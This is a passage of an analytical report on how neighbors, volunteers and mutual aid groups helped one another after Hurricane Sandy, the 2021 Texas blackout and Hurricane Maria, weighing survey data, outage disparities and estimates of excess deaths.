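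The two figures may also count different things. The Red Cross figure, from a Red Cross article of December 2012, covers people the organization deployed. Occupy Sandy let almost anyone join, and its database held contact details for tens of thousands of people. If the 60,000 includes everyone who signed up or came once, the two figures aren't comparable, and a count of hours worked could look quite different.

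Still, the figure is not absurd. In the AP-NORC interviews, 24 percent of adults in the affected region said they had done extra volunteer work for an organization in the weeks after Sandy. Millions of people live in those counties, so even if many respondents exaggerated, total volunteering must have far exceeded 60,000 people. The number is a rough guide to how many people the network reached, but the ratio deserves little weight.

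### What the Homeland Security study found

Ambinder and colleagues worked from June to August 2013. They interviewed 27 people involved in the response, nine of them core members of Occupy Sandy, contacted 35 relief organizations, visited sites in New York and New Jersey, and read the network's own meeting notes. They promised not to name the people they interviewed, which probably made officials more candid. They identified five reasons for the network's success:

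1. Its horizontal structure let volunteers act and change course quickly.
2. Social media brought in volunteers and reports of needs, and free software helped match the two.
3. Occupy Wall Street's existing contacts and online accounts gave it a start within days.
4. Churches, community centers and shops supplied space and local trust.
5. It published its meeting notes and accounts, which reassured members and outsiders.

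These reasons are plausible, but the method cannot show which of them mattered. The team chose a network already famous for succeeding and did not study one that had the same structure and tools but failed. They also spoke mainly to organizers and relief officials, so their account of how well the network met people's needs comes mostly from the people trying to meet them. The third and fourth reasons have the best support, because Douglas and colleagues, in their own fieldwork, also found that the network did better where it had a local organization to work with.

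The study also named four weaknesses in official relief. FEMA's policy of involving the "whole community" had not made enough room for grassroots groups. Relief organizations had no shared picture of who needed help and who was already providing it. Training for FEMA's volunteer neighborhood emergency teams did not cover using social media in a disaster. The FEMA staff responsible for working with voluntary groups were overstretched, arrived after the storm, and spent much of their time on the large charities.

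The lack of a shared picture of the response is the problem most relevant to a communications failure. In New York, even agencies and volunteers with working phones and internet wasted time finding out what others were doing. So even with a working network, people have to agree to put their information in the same place to coordinate a response.

### What residents said

Most people got help from someone they knew, despite the attention Occupy Sandy received. AP-NORC interviewers asked residents of the affected region whom they turned to because of the storm and how much that source was able to help.

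| Source of help | Asked for help | Of those who asked, said it helped "a great deal" or "quite a bit" |
|---|---|---|
| Friends, family and neighbors within a mile | 31% | 63% |
| Friends and family farther away | 27% | 60% |
| Local utilities | 19% | 31% |
| Federal government, including FEMA | 16% | 19% |
| Police, fire, ambulance and hospitals | 9% | 60% |
| Relief organizations such as the Red Cross | 5% | 54% |

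The figures in the last column are less reliable for the smaller groups, since only 60 respondents had asked a relief organization for help and 99 had asked the emergency services. People who asked the emergency services were about as satisfied as those who asked neighbors. Neighbors ranked higher overall mostly because so many more people asked them.

Only 7 percent said they had received help from a group of volunteers who had organized in response to the storm. That includes groups other than Occupy Sandy, but the sample also included many people who did not need help, since 45 percent said the storm had affected them little or not at all. By contrast, about half said people in their neighborhood had shared food or water, and nearly as many said people had shared generators or access to power. Eleven percent reported looting or theft in their neighborhood, and 28 percent reported hoarding.

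In the same survey, 73 percent had communicated by talking in person, nearly as many as had used a cellphone, while 31 percent had used Facebook and 7 percent Twitter. Help after Sandy came mainly from neighbors and from the rest of the city and country. Neighbors could share a generator without the internet, but bringing strangers and goods to a particular door was much harder without it, so a long internet failure would hurt that part of the response most.

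Some online volunteers may have been local. Douglas and colleagues cite a figure that 73 percent of unofficial emergency volunteers lived in affected communities.

The AP-NORC Center's *Two Years after Superstorm Sandy* reports a survey of 1,009 residents of 12 badly hit neighborhoods, chosen to include rich and poor areas and fast and slow recoveries. Neighbors again ranked highest, with 69 percent of residents saying neighbors had helped the area recover, compared with 57 percent for local government and 55 percent for FEMA and the rest of the federal government. Neighborhood organizations ranked lowest, at 37 percent, which is a reason not to treat "the community" as one thing.

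Among residents of neighborhoods the storm had affected, 72 percent said their neighborhood had mostly or completely recovered, while 27 percent said it was halfway there or less. In the 2013 survey, people in slowly recovering areas were less likely to trust others and more likely to report looting and vandalism. In the later survey, about three in ten residents thought their neighborhood was well prepared for another disaster if it had strong informal social control, meaning that people there would step in to stop a fight or vandalism. Only one in ten thought so where such control was weak. The gap was similar in richer and poorer neighborhoods.

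The researchers concluded that social ties make neighborhoods more resilient. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they measured resilience by residents' own opinions of how ready their neighborhood was and how fast it would recover. People who like their neighbors may be more optimistic. A slow recovery could also wear down trust, in which case the cause would run the other way. When residents explained in their own words why they had or had not recovered, they talked about damage, repairs, utilities, insurance and money, and very few mentioned neighbors or social ties.

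### Gaps, broken promises and wary agencies

Coverage depended on whether volunteers could find indoor space. In Sheepshead Bay, in southern Brooklyn, they had only a table on a street corner, and a month after the storm one member worried openly that the site would not last the winter. By January they had moved into a donated trailer. Volunteers in Coney Island also began with a stand on a corner, but the president of a tenants' association got them into community centers inside public housing. By late November they were working from six developments and trying to reach homebound residents. Another grassroots group had listed about 700 of these residents. Volunteers had the same tools in both places, so the difference was probably that Coney Island had a local contact who could get them into buildings.

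Even well-known sites could be thinly staffed. At a meeting on November 20, a volunteer from Far Rockaway, at the eastern end of the peninsula, called Occupy Sandy's deliveries there "hit-or-miss." A few people were trying to look after housing projects with 10,000 official residents, where some apartments held 14 people and many still had no heat.

The freedom that let the network act quickly also made it hard to hold accountable. If a volunteer promised to come back and did not, nobody was responsible for keeping the promise. One member presented herself as a microbiologist and gave advice on mold until others learned she had not finished college. Doctors who brought medicine to people trapped in their homes knew they could not always be sure the right drug was going to the right patient. By the end of July 2013 the network had raised about $1.38 million and allocated a little less than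 half of it, which led some community activists to ask what would happen to the rest.

This made handing work over difficult. The head of one major New York relief organization told Ambinder and colleagues that he had worked well with individual members but would never sign a formal partnership with the network, and advised others not to. But the head of a national relief coalition said he would welcome the network as a member. Ten months after the storm, only 30 to 40 people were still active each day.

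Politics added to the friction with agencies. A Red Cross official who oversaw volunteers in New York said he had been told not to work with Occupy Sandy because of its link to Occupy Wall Street. FEMA staff had to ask whether they could talk to its members, and were told they could as long as the volunteers were not breaking the law. Relations improved once officials saw the work. FEMA gave volunteers protective masks and suits and let them use a warehouse. On Christmas Eve, its staff asked the network to help an older woman who had no heat, because they could not do it themselves. Five volunteers got the heat running.

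### The Cajun Navy and later disasters

When Hurricane Harvey flooded the Houston area in August 2017, a loose group of Louisiana boat owners called the Cajun Navy drove to Texas and helped with hundreds of rescues. Douglas and colleagues present the group, alongside Occupy Sandy, as a case of people organizing themselves through social media. The Cajun Navy's equipment was its boats and trucks, so it had little use for churches and storerooms. It depended on volunteer dispatchers at home in Louisiana, who listened to emergency radio and searched Facebook for people who could not get through to 911. Rescuers navigated with Waze and talked over Zello, a phone app that works like a walkie-talkie.

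Both networks therefore had coordinators outside the worst damage. Occupy Sandy used the internet mostly to gather people and goods, while the Cajun Navy later also used it to send specific boats to specific houses for rescues.

That pattern has continued. In the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, many residents tracked the flames on Watch Duty, a nonprofit's phone app that staff and volunteers update from emergency radio traffic, and the Mutual Aid LA Network kept a shared online spreadsheet of shelters and supplies. These cases suggest that volunteers depend on the internet more than they did during Sandy, because they now use online tools to follow the danger as well as to collect donations. However, a few prominent cases from different kinds of disaster cannot show how much most volunteers depend on it.

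Growing dependence on the internet matters less if people keep an older method, and the Cajun Navy still used phone calls and emergency radio channels. But the Zello app sends speech over the internet, so a rescuer who has replaced a radio with Zello has neither a radio nor a working app when the network goes down.

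## Neighbors in the same blackout: Texas in February 2021

After Sandy, volunteers in New York could usually reach a building with power by crossing into another part of the city. Many Texans had no such place nearby in February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri froze the state and the electricity failed during the coldest days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid (NERC). The storm is a test of whether people can still help one another when their neighbors have lost the same things.

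### Evidence that social ties save lives

Social capital comes in three kinds. Bonding capital connects people who are alike, such as relatives or members of one congregation. Bridging capital connects people across groups, such as neighbors of different incomes who met through a school. Linking capital connects people to those in power, as when a tenants' leader can get a city official on the phone.

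*Integrating social capital with urban infrastructure networks for more resilient cities* (2025) notes that scholars disagree about whether social capital belongs to individuals or to communities. In the paper's view, a community has a lot of social capital only if ties are spread fairly evenly among residents, so a few well-connected people do not make up for many isolated ones. The paper also quotes Russell Dynes, who thought social capital was the only kind of capital that emergencies quickly renew. In a blackout, for example, trust may well grow while supplies of batteries and firewood run down.

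The political scientist Daniel Aldrich did the best-known statistical work on social capital in disasters. He tracked the population of Kobe's nine wards before and after the 1995 earthquake and measured social capital by the number of nonprofit organizations residents created per capita. This measure predicted a ward's population recovery better than earthquake damage, population density or economic resources did. Aldrich and the economist Yasuyuki Sawada later compared 133 municipalities in Tohoku, the region of northeastern Japan that the 2011 tsunami hit. The share of residents who died ranged from zero to about a tenth. Death rates were higher where the wave was higher, and lower where there was more social capital, which they measured by low crime rates.

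The sociologist Eric Klinenberg studied the 1995 Chicago heat wave, which killed 739 people in five days. He compared two adjoining neighborhoods, North Lawndale and South Lawndale, with similar shares of older people who were poor or lived alone. About 40 of every 100,000 residents died in North Lawndale and about 4 in South Lawndale. Klinenberg argued that South Lawndale's busy shopping streets drew older people out of their apartments, while empty lots and violent crime kept North Lawndale's residents indoors.

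Social ties are hard to separate from wealth in these studies. People with money and free time find it easier to found a nonprofit, and low crime can reflect prosperity as much as trust. Aldrich controlled for economic conditions, but he had only nine wards, each with a great many people. Klinenberg's comparison handles poverty better because both neighborhoods were poor, but they differed in ethnicity, crime and the number of abandoned buildings. A case-control study of the same heat wave by Jan Semenza and colleagues found that living alone roughly doubled the odds of death and a working air conditioner cut them by about 70 percent.

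Helpers in these cases also had somewhere safe to take people. Most of Chicago kept its electricity, so a neighbor could take an older person somewhere cool, and in Tohoku the high ground had room for everyone. None of the three studies shows how much social ties help when the neighbor's home is just as cold.

### Why the rotating cuts stopped rotating

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If demand stays above supply, generators shut down to avoid damage, and the system can collapse. Early on February 15, with power plants failing, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers.

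The blackout combined a common-cause failure, in which the cold disabled many plants at once, with a cascading failure, in which the power and gas shortages worsened each other. FERC and NERC attribute 44 percent of the generating outages across the south-central states to freezing and 31 percent to fuel problems. Texas gas production fell 70 percent below its January average as wells and processing plants froze. Power cuts also shut down gas facilities, most of which were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers, and that left gas-fired power plants with even less fuel. For more than two days about 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, nearly half of the state's record winter demand. At the worst point ERCOT had cut 20,000 megawatts of demand.

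ERCOT had announced outages of about 45 minutes at a time. To rotate them, a utility switches off one group of circuits, then restores it and switches off another. ERCOT's slides for a legislative hearing on February 25, which the blogger Des reposted, attribute the failure of this rotation to a very large shortage and the many circuits that carried critical load. Utilities avoid cutting circuits that serve places like hospitals, so they had to cover the whole shortage by cutting the others. Once nearly all of those were off, a utility had almost none left to switch off so that it could restore one.

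Whether a home kept power therefore depended partly on its circuit. For *Surviving Winter Storm Uri*, Leon-Corwin interviewed 22 residents of the Dallas–Fort Worth area, five of whom had lost neither power nor water. One of the five, a woman who lived near a hospital, felt guilty that being able to afford a house there had kept her lights on. Another resident praised neighbors who offered firewood. Leon-Corwin found that social capital had both benefits and limits, but interviews with 22 people recruited partly through one another cannot show how common either was.

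### What people lost and where they went

From March 9 to 19, 2021, the University of Houston surveyed 1,500 adults in the area ERCOT serves. Its Hobby School of Public Affairs reported the results in *The Winter Storm of 2021*. A second Hobby School report, *The Effects of the Winter Storm of 2021 in Harris County*, covers 513 residents of the county, which includes most of Houston.

| | ERCOT area | Harris County |
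|---|---|---|
| Lost power | 69% | 91% |
| Average hours without power, for those who lost it | 42 | 49 |
| Longest single outage, average hours | 31 | 39 |
| Lost running water | 49% | 65% |
| Average hours without running water, for those who lost it | 52 | 56 |
| Left home, of those who lost power | 18% | 26% |
| Went to a local relative, of those who left | 44% | 52% |
| Heated with a gas oven or cooktop, of those who stayed | 26% | 34% |
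| Used a grill or smoker indoors, of those who stayed | 8% | 9% |
| Used an outdoor propane heater indoors, of those who stayed | 5% | 8% |

Relatives and friends took in far more people than official shelters did. Across the ERCOT area, 18 percent of those who left home went to a local friend and 13 percent to a hotel, but only 2 percent to a public or church shelter. *Household Adaptations to and Impacts from Electric Power and Water Outages* (Soleimani, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern among people recruited through Facebook groups. Of 154 households that lost electricity, 33 stayed with relatives or friends, 7 went to a hotel and 3 went to a warming center.

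Households with longer outages were more likely to stay with relatives or friends, but households that felt more connected to their neighborhood were not. This is mild evidence that people did not rely mainly on neighbors for a place to stay. However, the sample was small, and whiter, more female and better educated than the population, so a modest effect of neighborhood ties could have gone undetected.

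Neighbors mattered more as a source of news. In the ERCOT area, 63 percent of respondents relied on neighbors and friends at least a little for information about the storm, second only to the 68 percent who relied on local television news. But only 16 percent relied on neighbors and friends a great deal, and 81 percent thought more timely and accurate information would have helped. Neighbors can pass on the address of a warming center, but they are unlikely to know when the power will return.

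A shared loss does not seem to have stopped people in Harris County from helping each other. Nearly everyone there lost power, yet residents were more likely than Texans as a whole to leave home, and those who left were more likely to go to relatives.

The explanation may be that they did not all lose power at the same time. If 91 percent of residents lost power for an average of 49 hours, the average over all residents was about 45 hours. ERCOT's cuts lasted nearly three days, so even if almost all of the lost hours fell in that period, only a little over 60 percent of homes were dark at a typical moment. The same calculation for the whole ERCOT area gives about 40 percent. These rough figures suggest that even in Houston more than a third of homes had power at a typical moment. Many families probably had a relative in one of them, across town on another circuit. The share of homes that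 are dark at the same time limits how much people can help each other, and it can be much smaller than the share that lose power at some point.

### Who was in the dark longest

The outages also lasted longer for some groups than for others. *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 753 randomly selected households in eight Texas metropolitan areas, surveyed by telephone in July 2021. After adjustment for income, home ownership, the severity of the freeze and other differences, Black householders went an estimated 58.6 hours without power, compared with 34.8 for white householders, and 57.0 hours without piped water, compared with 31.6. Households with children lost power for 45.7 hours and those without for 34.3. Renters also had longer outages than owners, but that result did not hold in some of the researchers'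 checks.

The gap was much smaller in the Hobby School's statewide survey. Black Texans were more likely than white Texans to lose power (76 percent against 66), but their outages were slightly shorter (37 hours against 41). Counting people who never lost power, the average time without it was almost the same for both groups. The Hobby School asked people within a month of the storm, while Grineski and colleagues asked five months later and had only 81 Black householders in their sample. But the Hobby School did not adjust for other differences between households.

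Other work indicates that the gap was probably real, though its size is uncertain. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* combined data on people's activity, visits to businesses and calls to the city's 311 helpline for each census tract in Harris County, and found that low-income and minority areas fared worse. Grineski and colleagues also cite an analysis in which about half the people in areas with many minority residents had a nighttime blackout, compared with a tenth in mostly white areas.

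Unequal outages undermine bonding capital in particular. If whole neighborhoods lose power together, and people's closest ties are to others like themselves who live nearby, then the people they would naturally ask for help have no power either. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported on Marleny Almendarez, a single mother in Pleasant Grove, a mostly Hispanic and Black part of Dallas. Her household had eight people from three generations but no heat, and they got through the first night under every blanket they could find. On the second night, Almendarez was ready to sleep in the car with the children.

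An outage also uses up people's time. Peterson, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the household burdens of infrastructure disruptions in Texas*, surveyed 832 affected households from a commercial online panel. The households spent an average of 10.8 extra hours coping, and three-quarters spent extra money. Longer outages took more time and money, and low-income households, households with children and those with disabled members carried heavier burdens. People who had been through a long outage before lost just as much but reported a smaller drop in life satisfaction. People who are busy finding water and keeping children warm have less time to check on others, a limit that volunteers in an undamaged area do not face.

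### What neighbors and mutual aid groups gave

Much of the most effective help in the Texas blackout came from people who had kept their power. According to KUT's *We Can Take Care Of Each Other* (2021), Brandi Prejean's house was one of about a dozen that still had electricity in a southwest Austin neighborhood. Prejean set out every power strip in the front room and posted an invitation in the neighborhood's Facebook group, and more than four dozen people came to charge phones and laptops. Across the city, Ben Lang and Adeline Hill cooked for families who had asked for food online. Shaleiah Fox took in two families from the small circle the Foxes were already seeing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

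The Texas Tribune's *Texans used mutual aid to help their communities through a devastating winter storm* (2021) reports that about 30 people slept on the floor of the smallest church in Pearsall, a small town southwest of San Antonio, because it had electricity and some water. The pastor began cooking with meat from a deep freezer he had filled at the start of the pandemic. Others then donated food, including a 300-pound pig from a tire shop, and the kitchen made more than 500 plates of food in four days.

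Mutual aid groups gave mostly money and things money could buy. Students in Austin raised $12,000, much of it through the payment app Venmo, and paid for hotel rooms and meals. Austin Mutual Aid raised hundreds of thousands of dollars in a week. CrowdSource Rescue, a Houston group formed after Hurricane Harvey, took generators to assisted living homes and others without power. It began with five generators and ended with 56, most of them donated.

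All of Mutual Aid Houston's core volunteers lost power, water and phone signal, and one of its founders told the Tribune that they "could hardly communicate with each other, much less really organize." The group eventually paid out almost $200,000, but much of the money arrived after the worst cold, and it had to come from people whose phones and banks still worked. A similar group in Dallas did better. YES! Magazine's *Social Connections Save Lives During Climate Emergencies* describes how volunteers from Lucha Dallas gave homeless people soup, hotel money, and warm clothing and sleeping bags, which are just as useful without power. They did this during the storm, although the founder's own home had no power or heat.

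These stories come from reporters looking for people who were helping, and newspapers rarely cover streets where nobody had anything to give. Andresen, in *Texans Strong Social Capital and the Perceived Absence of Leadership*, analyzed 77 newspaper articles and concluded that Texans had strong social capital, partly because they took neighbors in despite the pandemic.

### A street of 50 homes

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether neighbors lose heat together. Imagine a street of 50 homes where heating fails during a cold spell. Suppose each home that still has heat will take in two other families, and each family knows four others, scattered at random along the street, well enough to ask.

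| | 5 homes lose heat | 45 homes lose heat |
|---|---|---|
| Homes that can host | 45 | 5 |
| Places for families | 90 | 10 |
| Families left without a place | 0 | 35 |
| Chance that a cold family knows no one with heat | About 1 in 200,000 | 64% |

Stronger ties have a limited effect because they don't add heated places. If every family knew eight others instead of four, the chance of knowing no one with heat would fall from 64 to 39 percent, but there would still be ten places for 45 families. Ties would affect who got the places and how quickly, but 35 families would stay cold however strong the ties were.

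If the same 45 cold homes were spread over nine such streets, with five on each, every family would have a place. The losses on the single street are correlated, meaning that when one home loses heat, the next one probably has too. If the rotation of outages had worked, it would have broken that correlation, because a street would have lost power while others nearby still had it.

Some households can also stay warm with a fireplace or stove. In the Hobby School's statewide survey, 16 percent of those who stayed home without power heated with a wood fireplace or stove and 15 percent with a gas fireplace. If the same were true on this street and no home had both, 14 of the 45 homes that lost their heating would still have one warm room. Together with the five homes that never lost their heating, they could take in 38 families, more than the remaining 31. If an attack or automation failure also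 stopped the gas, only seven of the 45 homes would still have a warm room, and 14 families would have nowhere to go.

The example overstates how hard it is for neighbors to help each other, because heat is unusually hard to share without a working source. In a mild-weather blackout, they would mainly need light, food and a charged phone, and a household can split a pot of rice with no power. But the example also understates the difficulty by covering only one resource, since nearly half of Texas residents lost running water too.

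### Deaths behind closed doors

The official death toll in Texas was 246, and Grineski and colleagues cite an estimate of about 700 with indirect deaths included. The state health department attributed about two-thirds of the official deaths to extreme cold and 19 to carbon monoxide. Neighbors with a warm room could have saved some of the people who froze, if they had known about them. FERC and NERC mention a disabled 60-year-old man who died of hypothermia, and a mother and her seven-year-old daughter who died of carbon monoxide poisoning. A family poisoned while trying to keep warm may seem from outside to be coping, and the gas can kill them before anyone checks on them.

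Preventing other deaths would have taken more than a neighbor could give. In the Hobby School's statewide survey, 15 percent of respondents said the outages had harmed a family member who depended on electric medical equipment. Helping someone in that position takes a generator and fuel, or a working hospital and a passable road. In the Sierra Club's *Texas Storm Uri Hit People With Disabilities Hard*, a disabled Texan whose apartment had flooded said the fire department had said to sit tight because there was nowhere to go. Nursing homes had staff on site, but 231 of the 1,174 in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* lost power or water, and their residents' mortality rate rose by 0.13 percentage points relative to that of residents in other homes.

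People also die in blackouts in mild weather. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours in spring weather, and officials reported eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that about 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the next two days, with a plausible range from 28 to 300. They found no increase in Portugal. The rise in Spain was concentrated among women aged 85 and over, and most of it came after power returned, when neighbors had little reason to keep checking on them.

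## When outside help is slow: Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

The Texas blackouts ended within four days, but after Hurricane Maria the average household in Puerto Rico went 84 days without electricity, 68 without running water and 41 without cellphone coverage. These figures come from *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018. They cover only the period through December 31, 2017, when many homes still had no power, so the full outages lasted longer.

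Maria crossed Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma had damaged it. The island is a US territory and was then home to about 3.4 million people. Outside supplies could come only by sea or air, so Maria is a hard test of how well people can help one another while they wait.

### Disasters and catastrophes

Quarantelli (2000) argued in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* that catastrophes differ from disasters in kind as well as in size, and gave four features that distinguish them. After Katrina, the SSRC essay added two more, about news coverage and national politics.

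| In a catastrophe | Quarantelli's example | Puerto Rico after Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Most buildings suffer heavy damage, including those of the emergency services | Hurricane Hugo wrecked more than 90 percent of homes on St. Croix; the 1985 Mexico City earthquake destroyed under 2 percent of the city's housing | Partly: power and phones failed almost everywhere, but most survivors stayed in their damaged homes |
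| Local officials cannot do their usual work | After Hurricane Andrew, Florida social workers could not reach their clients | Partly: mayors lost contact with the capital, but some town governments kept working |
| Nearby communities cannot help | Towns in southern Mississippi got nothing from New Orleans after Katrina | Yes: the storm hit the whole island and the US Virgin Islands next to it |
| Most everyday services stop at once | Much of Mexico City carried on almost normally in 1985 | Yes |
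| National news outlets dominate coverage and check rumors less | Stories of violence after Katrina | Unclear |
| National leaders become directly involved | Katrina | Yes: even the number of deaths became a political dispute |

The same loss is more serious in a smaller community. Quarantelli pointed out that suddenly losing 50 homes might not even count as a disaster in a large metropolitan area but would be a catastrophe for a small village.

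Maria clearly disrupted services and help from nearby, but it is doubtful that it destroyed buildings as widely as Hugo did on St. Croix. After Hugo, people there could not move in with relatives, because the relatives' houses were gone too. In Puerto Rico, 521 of the 9,522 people covered by Kishore and colleagues' survey had moved into their current household because of the storm, so many families still had a house they could share, although it usually had no power or water.

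Quarantelli expected individuals to behave much the same in disasters and catastrophes, but he expected organizations to do worse in catastrophes, with slower assessments, poorer information and more trouble coordinating. FEMA's own account of Maria supports his prediction about organizations.

### Why supplies were slow

After Irma, FEMA sent out most of the emergency goods in its Puerto Rico warehouse, including 90 percent of the bottled water, 61 percent of the meals and all the tarps and cots by September 15, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FEMA Emptied Its Puerto Rico Warehouse Just Before Maria Struck*. Maria then closed the ports. According to FEMA's (2018) review of the season, a barge reached San Juan on September 23 with 924,000 liters of water, 6,000 cots and 31 generators. That was enough water for about a cup per resident. Barges from the mainland took six or seven days on average,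 plus time to load and unload.

The goods then had to cross the island. FEMA planned for states and territories to hand out supplies themselves, as Texas and Florida had done after their hurricanes that summer, but Puerto Rico was not prepared to. Debris blocked the roads, and FEMA could not hire enough truck drivers, because most local contractors were survivors too. Many containers were labeled only "disaster supplies," so staff had to open them to see what was inside.

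In the system that eventually worked, FEMA and other federal agencies moved food and water to regional depots, the National Guard passed them to the 78 municipalities, and the municipalities gave them out with the help of local organizations. Volunteers therefore helped deliver official aid as well as substituting for it.

FEMA's *2017 Hurricane After-Action Report* (2025), a reply to press criticism, maintains that supplies "did not run out," although distributing them was difficult. That may well be true of FEMA's total stock, but the stock would not have helped a village whose water was still at sea or in an unmarked container in San Juan.

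Officials also did not know where the need was greatest. A week after the storm, FEMA had no information on the condition of 37 of the island's 69 hospitals. Inspection teams traveled by helicopter and sometimes had to fly back to report their findings because they could not call. More than 5,400 online volunteers searched images and other sources for information on hospitals, roads and fuel supplies. FEMA found this useful but had to check it on the ground. Most of the volunteers were presumably outside Puerto Rico, since they needed a working internet connection.

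### How word traveled

Three days after the storm, both of Puerto Rico's emergency call centers were working normally, according to their phone company, but few people could call them. The FCC's *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Hurricane Maria* (2017) lists 95.6 percent of the island's cell sites as out of service, including every site in 48 of the 78 municipalities.

*Resilience of Communities in Puerto Rico Following Hurricane Maria* (Andrade, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how towns managed without phones. In April 2018 the researchers interviewed 22 people in seven municipalities, chosen to cover every region of the island. The interviewees included mayors, police officers, health workers, clergy and community leaders. The researchers then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

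Some of the successful response began before the storm. One town had a contact person in each of its 14 neighborhoods. Community leaders listed the bedridden people in their areas, along with the nurses, police officers and firefighters who could help. One leader described compiling the list in a WhatsApp chat and handing it to the town's emergency office. WhatsApp stopped working when Maria hit, but by then the leaders knew whom to look for. Municipal teams also went door to door and moved people out of flood zones and weak houses, sometimes into a neighbor's home.

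Afterward, people carried messages themselves. A faith leader said news traveled on foot and by word of mouth. A community leader rode in a pickup truck with young men who cleared branches from the road and passed on messages as they went. Vans with loudspeakers announced where the town would hand out food. In one town, police officers worked 12- to 16-hour shifts visiting every area, and teams met the mayor each afternoon to report and get instructions. Another town put its rescue and cleanup crews on the police radio frequency, which as many as 200 people had to share. Amateur radio operators also passed messages.

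These methods worked within a town but poorly beyond it. One mayor thought none of the mayors' satellite phones had worked. For weeks, some towns could reach the central government only by sending someone to San Juan, which used scarce fuel. One police commissioner made the trip about three times. A physician described mayors standing in line at the command center to make requests. Quarantelli had predicted this kind of competition among stricken communities for the same incoming aid.

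Andrade and colleagues found their interviewees by contacting mayors first and then asking for further names, so they mostly heard from people describing their own work. Anyone the neighborhood contact forgot is unlikely to appear in such a study. The researchers did notice that interviewees described lists and visits for people who were ill or lived in unsafe houses, but nothing similar for people who could not afford to stock up on food, water or medicine.

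### Kitchens, lamps and mutual aid centers

Some communities set up mutual aid centers (*Centros de Apoyo Mutuo*), which were more permanent than message chains. Comedores Sociales, a group that had served low-cost meals to students before the storm, opened one in Caguas, a city south of San Juan. People who ate there could contribute money, food or work. Groups elsewhere copied the idea, and within months there were about a dozen centers.

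In Mariana, a hillside community in the eastern municipality of Humacao, residents set up a kitchen that fed several hundred people a day, and later added laundry and internet access. In the mountain town of Adjuntas, the environmental organization Casa Pueblo had run its building on solar panels since 1999, so it had electricity when the rest of the town had none. Residents charged phones and plugged in breathing equipment there. Casa Pueblo also gave out about 14,000 solar lamps in Adjuntas, which has fewer than 20,000 people, and elsewhere.

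The centers reached far fewer people in total. If a dozen of them each fed 300 people a day, they served 3,600 people, or about one resident in 950. Casa Pueblo's lamps reached more people because a lamp, once delivered, needs no cook, kitchen or fuel. Most Puerto Ricans must have relied on their own supplies, relatives and neighbors, as most people in New York did after Sandy.

A 2025 study in the journal *Geoforum* compares Comedores Sociales with PECES, an organization in the coastal community of Punta Santiago, also in Humacao. According to a summary by Rutgers University, where two of the study's co-authors work, PECES gave out food, cleaned streets, rebuilt homes, offered job training and kept its alternative high school open. Comedores Sociales took over an abandoned building and turned it into a center for meals and basic services. The co-authors argue that both groups succeeded because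 they asked people what they needed and built lasting institutions, and trace the slow official response to Puerto Rico's history as a US colony.

The comparison describes how such groups can last, but it cannot show how often they appear, since both cases are groups that survived. PECES also had unusual help. Some of its supplies came by helicopter through a partnership with the Center for the New Economy, a research institute in San Juan. This partnership is an example of linking social capital, and a community without one might have had to wait for the municipal truck. Co-author Kevon Rhiney praised the groups' capacity but added that "they shouldn't have to do it alone."

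### How many people died

By December 2017, Puerto Rico's official death toll from the hurricane was 64. The count was low partly because the island's forensic institute had to confirm each case, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it. Many doctors also did not know how to certify a death to which the storm had contributed indirectly, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*.

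Researchers therefore estimated excess deaths, the number above what they would have expected without the storm. Kishore and colleagues, most of them at Harvard, surveyed households about who had died in 2017, calculated a death rate and compared it with the official rate for the same period of 2016. Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018) used the island's death registry in the George Washington University study *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*. They fitted a statistical model to deaths from July 2010 to August 2017, allowing for age, sex, season and local poverty, and used it to predict how many people would normally have died. In *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) compared death certificates with those from the same dates a year earlier.

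| Study and assumption | Period | Excess deaths | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kishore and colleagues | September 20 to December 31 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |
| The same, adjusted for people who lived alone | September 20 to December 31 | 5,740 | 1,506 to 9,889 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, population as in census estimates | September to February | 1,191 | 836 to 1,544 |
| The same, allowing for people who left after the storm | September to February | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |
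| Cowan and colleagues | September 13 to March 31 | 1,650 | None given |

The Harvard interval is so wide because the survey found only 38 deaths after the hurricane (Harvard FXB Center, 2018). Chance alone could easily have made that number 26 or 50, and each death in the sample represented more than 300 on the island. The survey also could not count people who had lived alone and died, because no one was left in the household to report the death. The researchers adjusted for this by assuming that people living alone died at the 2016 rate.

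The George Washington figures are more precise, but they depend heavily on how many people left the island. If many left, fewer deaths would normally be expected among those who stayed, so the same number of deaths means a larger excess. The gap between the estimates with and without departures is much wider than the interval around either. The team preferred the estimate that allowed for departures, 2,975, and the Puerto Rican government adopted it. It is the most credible single number and lies well inside the Harvard interval. One reason for caution is that the people who left households in the Harvard survey had a median age of 25, against 50 for those who stayed. Young people seldom die, so their departure lowers expected deaths only a little, though the George Washington model did adjust for age.

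Deaths remained above normal after the emergency. According to George Washington report figures in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Maria Death Toll Upped to Nearly 3000 in Puerto Rico*, deaths were 27 percent above normal in September and October, 18 percent above in November and December, and 20 percent above in January and February. In the poorest municipalities, they were 43 percent above normal over the whole period. To prevent these deaths, people would have had to keep helping for six months.

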